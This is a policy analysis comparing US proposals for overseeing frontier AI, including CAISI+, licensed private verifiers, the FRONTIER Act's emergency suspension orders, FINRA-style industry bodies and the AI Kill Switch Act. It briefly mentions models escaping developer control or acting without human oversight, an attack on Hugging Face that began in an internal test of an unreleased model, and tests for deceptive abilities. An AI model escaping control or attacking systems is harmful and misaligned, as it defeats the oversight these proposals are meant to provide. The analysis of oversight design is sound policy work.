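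The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, called CAISI+. The memo is older than the other proposals and seems to date from 2025. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly seven to fifteen times CAISI's current appropriation. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million.

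The memo proposes spending part of that money on a small computing cluster, cut off from outside networks, that could withstand attacks by other governments. It would need this protection because some tests require a model's weights, and a centre that held several companies' weights would attract foreign spies. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for this kind of testing, far fewer than developers use for training.

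The proposal's most useful feature is guaranteed access to the President. The director would by law be the principal AI-risk adviser to the President and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. With these powers, CAISI's director could have called a meeting himself in June, when officials were deciding whether to restrict Anthropic's Fable.

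CAISI+ would still need developers' consent to access their models. The memo recommends only that the White House study whether the centre needs subpoenas, guaranteed access to models or powers over computing, and then report to Congress. This caution has some merit, because a new office can lose companies' trust before it has shown that it is competent. But it also means that the government could spend more than $150 million on a laboratory and a developer could still refuse to send it a model.

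### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to let CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

This resembles the duty to answer the NTSB, except that a company would have to answer instead of a government department. It also partly solves the problem of official secrecy, because the developer, not CAISI, would have to publish. A developer might summarise a bad result too favourably, so the law would need to require publication of CAISI's own conclusions, apart from details that could help an attacker.

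The plan's deadline is a serious weakness. If CAISI did not finish an evaluation in the time the law allowed, even because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes 30 days, and CAISI can run two at once. If four developers submit models in the same week, two could be released untested. Opponents of testing could also weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the law.

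OpenAI reasonably argues that without a deadline, the government could block a model by never finishing the test. Congress could reduce the opposite risk, that the deadline passes before testing is complete, by guaranteeing CAISI's funding and by starting the testing period only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need.

The evaluations would cover public releases. For models that a company uses internally, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI has certified. These assessors would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. But the blueprint's duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill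 Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI might not have had to report that attack under its own proposal.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another way to make up for CAISI's small staff is to have private organisations do most of the checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed this in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. CAISI would license "independent verification organisations". Large developers would have to hire one, give it access to company materials and let it judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the verifiers would report their audits to CAISI.

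The draft never became a numbered bill. In July its sponsors turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill keeps the licensed verifiers but does not mention CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and receive their reports. The $100 million a year for CAISI that Vedomosti reported in November therefore seems to come from the June draft, not from the FRONTIER Act.

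The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires only the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. After a bad finding, the process would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.
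2. After a regular report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

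A developer that skipped the required steps could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The penalties mostly enforce procedure, so a developer that openly rejected a recommended correction would seem to have met its procedural duties, unless the Under Secretary had made the correction compulsory by rule. The bill allows such rules, so its effect would depend heavily on who held that post.

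#### What counts as safe enough

Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight in specified harmful ways, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

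Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes the test only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A verifier can check whether a safeguard works but, for the reasons Taleb gave, cannot tell a 3% chance from a 7% chance. The test also allows more danger as a model becomes more profitable, even though the people who gain may not be those who would suffer in an accident. A list of required precautions would be cruder, but verifiers could apply it consistently.

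#### Who pays the verifier

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings were far too favourable. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) makes this comparison about industry-funded AI oversight in general. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

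The FRONTIER Act would make it risky for verifiers to be lenient. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check a finding, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue over violations, which would make it harder for a friendly administration to suppress an unfavourable finding.

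These strong incentives might lead a verifier to protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness in each report, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was merely careless could lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims.

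### An industry body with government backing

A self-regulatory organisation would go further than private verifiers, because the industry's own body would also write the rules. The usual model is FINRA, whose power over brokers comes from Congress and the SEC. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, and its SEC-approved rules bind them with the force of law. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, but brokers can appeal FINRA's punishments to the SEC and then to a federal court.

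A developer that disliked a rule could leave a voluntary AI oversight body and go on selling its models. Rivals that agreed to delay their releases might also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Thomas (2026) therefore argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a full version of such a body needs a statute to make membership compulsory, make the rules binding and allow companies to cooperate on safety. In the meantime, he suggests, the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the agreement's standards. That would give companies a reason to join, though a weak one for those with few government customers.

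#### Three versions of the idea

Thomas's version is the most detailed. Developers would have to pass safety evaluations before deploying a model, even internally. The organisation would examine companies and order extra tests or closer monitoring. Its federal supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would handle the most serious cases and could fine a company or suspend a model after release. A fee on companies that supply computing power would fund the organisation, making it less dependent on any one developer. It could then pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to let a government agency do.

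Google proposed a FINRA-style body in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the President's June executive order. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had proved effective. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026.

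The third version came from inside the government. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it in July, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan aimed to satisfy both AI companies that disliked the improvised restrictions of June and Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking.

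There is no public sign that the White House adopted the plan. The accord that six companies signed in September borrowed the idea of self-policing but left out FINRA's compulsory membership, federal supervision and penalties. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that Bessent told a House committee that month that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture". Such capture is the most obvious danger of a FINRA-style body, though Bessent was not rejecting his own plan.

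#### Capture by the industry

The leading developers could use such a body to write rules that suit themselves, for example by requiring expensive tests that a new competitor could not afford. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He would also require each new independent governor to win support from both groups, and let the supervisor write a rule itself if the organisation responded inadequately to a request. He also expects members to watch one another, because some developer will always benefit from strict enforcement against a rival.

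This last argument works better for FINRA, which has thousands of members with varied interests. The handful of frontier developers compete fiercely, but they share an interest in keeping newcomers out and inspections light. Independent governors can also come to think like the industry, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". To guard against it, they propose that industry could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards that define a safe model.

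Another advantage of a private board, according to Thomas, is that the President could not dismiss its members. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a government regulator cannot offer its members as much protection. But the supervisor would have to approve every rule and could veto new board members, and the President could dismiss the supervisor. The board could therefore criticise the White House but could not make a rule the White House opposed.

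The body would also become a target for spies, since it would hold unreleased models from every leading company. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearances to handle secret findings, and separate reports for the public, the developer and the government. They want both measures settled before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more over time when nobody has set limits.

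### Emergency orders and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

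Critics can fairly object that a Secretary might use this power to punish a company that had displeased the President. The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk adds to the danger because it requires only the risk, not the disaster, to be "present or impending". A present chance of a distant disaster might therefore be enough to justify using the power.

The reply is that the government has already shown, with Fable, that it can shut down a model with far less protection for the developer than the bill would provide. Under the bill, an order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could also demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

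No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The Commerce Department might still impose export controls on the ground that foreigners should not have a model, so the bill might not have prevented the restriction on Fable.

The FRONTIER Act also gives technical advice a formal role in the decision, which CAISI lacked in June. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must also apply any relevant test methods the Secretary has published. This gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

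#### What the government would learn

The bill would give the government several kinds of information it lacks. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, which makes the definition broader than California's. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to summarize the risks from models they used internally, normally every three months. The bill would not require regular reports on the automation of AI research.

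The public would learn less. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and redacted audits, but the Under Secretary's main reporting duty would be to send Congress and the President an annual account of incidents with company names removed. Verifiers' reports held by the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

#### A post without an office

The bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, which provides only that the Commerce Secretary "shall" appoint the person. None of its nine sections sets up an office, provides a budget or allows higher pay for technical experts. The Under Secretary could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Yet this official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and build two confidential reporting systems. After that, the Under Secretary would have to license the verifiers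 and review developers' reports. With so few resources, the Under Secretary could easily fall behind on these duties.

The bill's supporters could answer that Congress can still add these provisions, and that an official who does not need Senate confirmation can start sooner. The OFR also began without a confirmed director, but its statute gave it a source of money. Senate confirmation, which the Commerce Department's other under secretaries normally go through, would also let lawmakers examine someone who would hold considerable power over the industry.

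#### A narrower shutdown bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. As of late November, the bill was before the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported.

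Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a similar attack. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover such an attack better because its reporting duties include models that a company uses only internally.

### A full regulator

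*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government the most power over developers' everyday conduct. The plan covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would test their models and inspect their practices. ARI compares the examiners to the Federal Reserve teams that work continually with the largest banks.

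Private verifiers could take over some inspections once there were enough good ones. ARI would route their fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign one of each developer's two verifiers. The government would always judge whether a company's framework was adequate. These rules do more than the FRONTIER Act to discourage verifiers from trying to please their customers.

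ARI's regulator would be stronger overall than the FRONTIER Act's, but its emergency power would be narrower. Under ARI's design, an order to halt development or recall a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave it to the developer to challenge an order in court.

The plan is also the only one of these to require detailed, regular reports on the automation of AI research. Each quarter, companies would report figures such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of those systems' output that a person checks. If the tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every four months, they will grow by about 68% between quarterly reports. ARI would therefore require a report within four business days of any major change.

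The main argument against a full regulator is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. To address this, ARI proposes revising the standards regularly and ending the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it. But ARI would also never let revisions reduce the level of safety already set. That stops companies from lobbying to weaken the rules, but it could make an early mistake hard to undo. If a regulator overestimated the danger of some ability and required a precaution against it, it could drop the precaution only by showing that the public would be just as safe without it. Companies might spend years on a precaution that achieved little.

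### The designs compared

The table lists the designs roughly from least federal power to most. It leaves out Bessent's plan because too few of its details are public.

| Design | Compulsory information | Power to stop a release | Funding | Who appoints the head | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | None reported | None reported | Yearly appropriation | Commerce Department | None reported |
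| CAISI+ | None at first | No | Yearly or multi-year appropriation | Not specified | Annual report to Congress |
| OpenAI | Tests before release; outside assessments; incidents | No | Appropriation | Not specified; reports to a cabinet member | Developers publish findings and their response |
| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers' audits; incidents | None reported | $100 million a year authorised | Commerce Secretary | Developers publish transparency reports |
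| Hassabis | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Eventually, as a condition of US sales | Industry | Not settled | Not settled |
| Thomas | Tests and inspections, including of internal models | Yes | Fee on computing suppliers | Board with an independent majority | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents; internal risks; verifiers' reports | Yes, by emergency order | Registration fees only | Commerce Secretary | Annual incident report to Congress; developers publish redacted audits |
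| ARI | Incidents; inspections; quarterly reports on automated research | Yes, through standards and emergency orders | Dedicated funding, source not specified | Not specified | Annual summary; public catalogue of frameworks |

### Would compulsory duties end voluntary cooperation?

Developers now voluntarily give CAISI material such as versions of their models with the safeguards removed. If the department that houses CAISI could use its test results to suspend a model, lawyers might advise companies to share only what was legally required. Pilots were similarly reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could penalize them.

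The FRONTIER Act may reduce this problem by accident. It does not mention CAISI, so voluntary testing could continue separately from the Under Secretary's work. But companies might not trust that separation, because the Commerce Secretary would oversee both. Thomas would instead make testing before release a core task of the new supervisor, giving up some goodwill in return for a right of access. ARI would protect companies that made truthful disclosures or corrected their own mistakes in good faith.

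Companies seem likely to cooperate somewhat less, especially over near-misses and early versions of models. That loss would probably be worth accepting, because voluntary sharing is least reliable when a company has something to hide. Congress could also copy part of the aviation system by barring officials from using voluntary test results to impose fines, which would give companies less reason to refuse tests. Officials could still act on the results in an emergency.

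### What could pass

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its biggest political problem is that it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Its sponsors were targeting laws like those in California and New York. A similar clause in the June draft would have lasted three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that this clause made it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

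Supporters of a single standard reply that a few companies selling the same models everywhere should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. A compromise is possible because most of the cost comes from conflicting rules, not stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a bill that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. She had not released the bill text a week later, and Broadband Breakfast did not know whether Obernolte would support the change. Lieu, who becomes one of the House Democrats' leaders in January, is also drafting a testing and auditing bill that would let states set stricter requirements.

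Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January has to start again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump could also veto a bill that passed both chambers. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted for it. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and resisted measures that might slow it down. He would have to concede much less to sign a bill that puts CAISI into law than one that creates a regulator.
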